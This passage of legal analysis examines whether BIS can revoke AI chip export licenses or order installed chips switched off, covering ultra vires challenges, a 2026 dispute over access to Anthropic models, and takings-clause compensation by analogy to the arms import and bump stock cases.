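The court also refused to examine whether BIS had enough facts or had explained them properly. It doubted that a company can bring an ultra vires claim on the ground that BIS broke its own regulations. The ruling was preliminary, so the court held only that Esquel was unlikely to win.

Under Esquel, a vendor whose license BIS has revoked would probably lose on most of the obvious complaints, such as that BIS misjudged the customer, gave no reasons or misapplied § 750.8. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the general practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. That may help challengers slightly, but the Esquel test is separate and stricter.

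A vendor would have a stronger case if it could cite an explicit statutory ban. Dong gives the example of § 4815(c) of ECRA, which forbids BIS to charge a fee in connection with a license application. Dong argues that the Trump administration broke this rule by demanding 15 percent, and later 25 percent, of Nvidia's revenue from certain chip sales to China. If BIS revoked a license because a vendor refused to pay such a share, the vendor could cite that ban.

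### Challenging an order to switch off chips

The hardest case would be an order to switch off chips that arrived lawfully under a license with no shutdown clause. This would arise, for example, if BIS invoked its power to revise licenses and ordered the Saudi operator to switch off its 6,000 installed chips.

The operator would argue that ECRA gives BIS power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers, but not over a foreign company's use of its own chips. On this view, BIS would be regulating use and calling it a license condition.

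The government would probably rely on its power under § 4813(a)(5) to impose license conditions on foreign persons, and on the catch-all power the court relied on in *Esquel*. It could also cite *B-West Imports, Inc. v. United States* (1996), in which another federal appeals court held that a power to "control" arms imports includes the power to ban them and to revoke permits. Judge Bryson wrote in that case that courts should read statutes on foreign affairs broadly.

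The operator has the better reading of ECRA. Of the two precedents, B-West was about restrictions on imports, and Esquel was about BIS's reason for restricting exports. Neither court held that the power to restrict trade includes the power to control how the buyer uses the goods afterward.

Even with the better reading of ECRA, the operator could still lose under the Esquel test. No provision of ECRA cited here expressly forbids BIS to regulate use, so the operator would have to argue that Congress barred BIS from regulating any act it left off its list of controlled acts. The Esquel court rejected a similar argument from silence.

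An American owner prosecuted for ignoring the order could raise the same argument as a defense. Prosecutors would have to prove that the owner broke the law, and the owner could respond that an order outside the statute creates no duty to obey. The owner wouldn't then need to bring an ultra vires claim, but its executives would risk prison if the defense failed.

### Lawsuits in 2026

The closest current test of BIS's power to control use concerns AI models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unless it obtained a license, and Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone. *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) described the order as an unprecedented use of export control law to target "mere usage".

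Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with Canadian developers, sued the US on June 23 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Legion claims that the order exceeds ECRA and that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 (MLex, 2026, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*). *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, supports part of this argument. Under the EAR, giving a foreigner access to technology generally counts as an export only if it reveals the technology, and someone who sends a prompt never sees the model's code or parameters.

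A ruling for Legion would help chip operators by limiting how broadly BIS can interpret "export". A ruling for the government would hurt them less than that would help, because Anthropic sends each answer from its own system to a user, whereas a Saudi operator running its own chips receives nothing new from the United States.

Other recent cases involve AI chips but don't contest a revocation. Two Nvidia stockholders sued in January for company records about the revenue-sharing deals (Montgomery, *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China*, 2026). In a Houston smuggling prosecution, a judge required the Justice Department to produce internal White House communications on China chip policy, then withdrew the demand (Bloomberg Law, *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records*, 2026).

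A company that sued over the November 2026 remote access rule would face the same limits on judicial review as Esquel.

### Why a withdrawn permit brings no compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. A company can claim compensation even if the government acted lawfully, but it has to show that it lost property. Courts have held that a trade permit doesn't give its holder a property right to future trade.

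The gun importer Mitchell Arms had permits to import about 9,000 assault rifles from Yugoslavia. In March 1989, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) told the company that it could rely on them. Mitchell confirmed an order, but ATF suspended the permits a week after its initial announcement and later revoked them. Customs refused to admit the rifles when they arrived.

In *Mitchell Arms, Inc. v. United States* (1993), the company claimed that its contract and import permits together had created a property interest. The Federal Circuit disagreed, holding that the government controlled arms imports so thoroughly that the company's expectation of selling the rifles in the United States was never a property right.

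The same court applied this reasoning in B-West after President Clinton banned arms imports from China in 1994. The importers' permits had always been revocable, so the importers had taken a known commercial risk. The court rejected their due process claim for the same reason.

A chip vendor's claim for compensation would almost certainly fail too. Every licensee has advance warning, in Section 750.8, that BIS can revoke a license without notice. If a revocation leaves the vendor with 3,000 unsold chips, the vendor still owns them and can look for another buyer.

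### A ban on using property already paid for

An owner of installed chips could distinguish Mitchell Arms, because Mitchell did not claim that the government had taken the rifles themselves. Syfert's *Mitchell Arms, Inc. v. United States* quotes the opinion's statement that the Fifth Amendment protects "the owner's relation as such to the physical thing", and a shutdown order would interfere with that relation.

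The best recent comparison is a case about bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster. In 2018, ATF classified them as illegal machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender them. The Federal Circuit at first rejected claims for compensation, reasoning that the owners had no property right that could defeat a valid application of an existing ban, as quoted on the Fed Circuit Blog. In 2024, the Supreme Court held that bump stocks were not machine guns, so the ban had never covered them, and some owners revived their claims.

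The government argued that it had taken nothing because the owners had destroyed their bump stocks themselves. The Court of Federal Claims rejected this argument in May 2025, and inversecondemnation (2025), a property law blog, quotes its conclusion that "a legal requirement is sufficient". In June 2026, in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2026), Judge Smith also let a claim by the manufacturer Slide Fire proceed. Slide Fire had destroyed more than 85,000 bump stocks, worth roughly $30 million to $102 million at the company's estimate of $350 to $1,200 each. The court has not yet awarded compensation for the devices.

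An order to destroy chips or hand them over to the government would closely resemble the bump stock rule. An order to switch them off would resemble it less, because the owner keeps the chips and may be able to sell them. Courts usually decide whether such a limit on use is a taking by weighing the owner's financial loss, its reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. An owner who could still sell $240 million worth of chips for $120 million would have a much weaker claim than one left with scrap. A claim over an eight-week shutdown would be weaker still.

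The government would argue that AI chips, like imported rifles, come with known restrictions. That argument is good against a buyer that accepted a shutdown clause, but less convincing against one whose license had no such clause, because the published rules contain no warning to buyers that BIS may stop ordinary use.

Slide Fire can also seek the cost of destroying its devices, on the theory that an unlawful rule made it pay for work the government would otherwise have had to fund. The court did not extend this theory to the value of the devices. By analogy, an American company might recover what it spent destroying chips under an unlawful order.

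### Obstacles for a foreign owner

The companies in these compensation cases were American, and a foreign operator would face further obstacles. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution, which would probably defeat a Saudi company's due process claim.

Foreign owners have a slightly better chance under takings law. In 2008 the Federal Circuit rejected an Uzbek citizen's claim over the destruction of a cafeteria beside the American embassy in Tashkent, because the owner lacked substantial connections to the United States. A Gulf operator that had bought billions of dollars' worth of American chips and served American customers could argue that its connections were much stronger. Under 28 U.S.C. § 2502, it would also have to show that its country lets Americans sue the government there.

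An American cloud company could face these obstacles too if its Saudi subsidiary owned the servers. A buyback clause in the supply contract would probably be worth more to a foreign operator than a constitutional claim.
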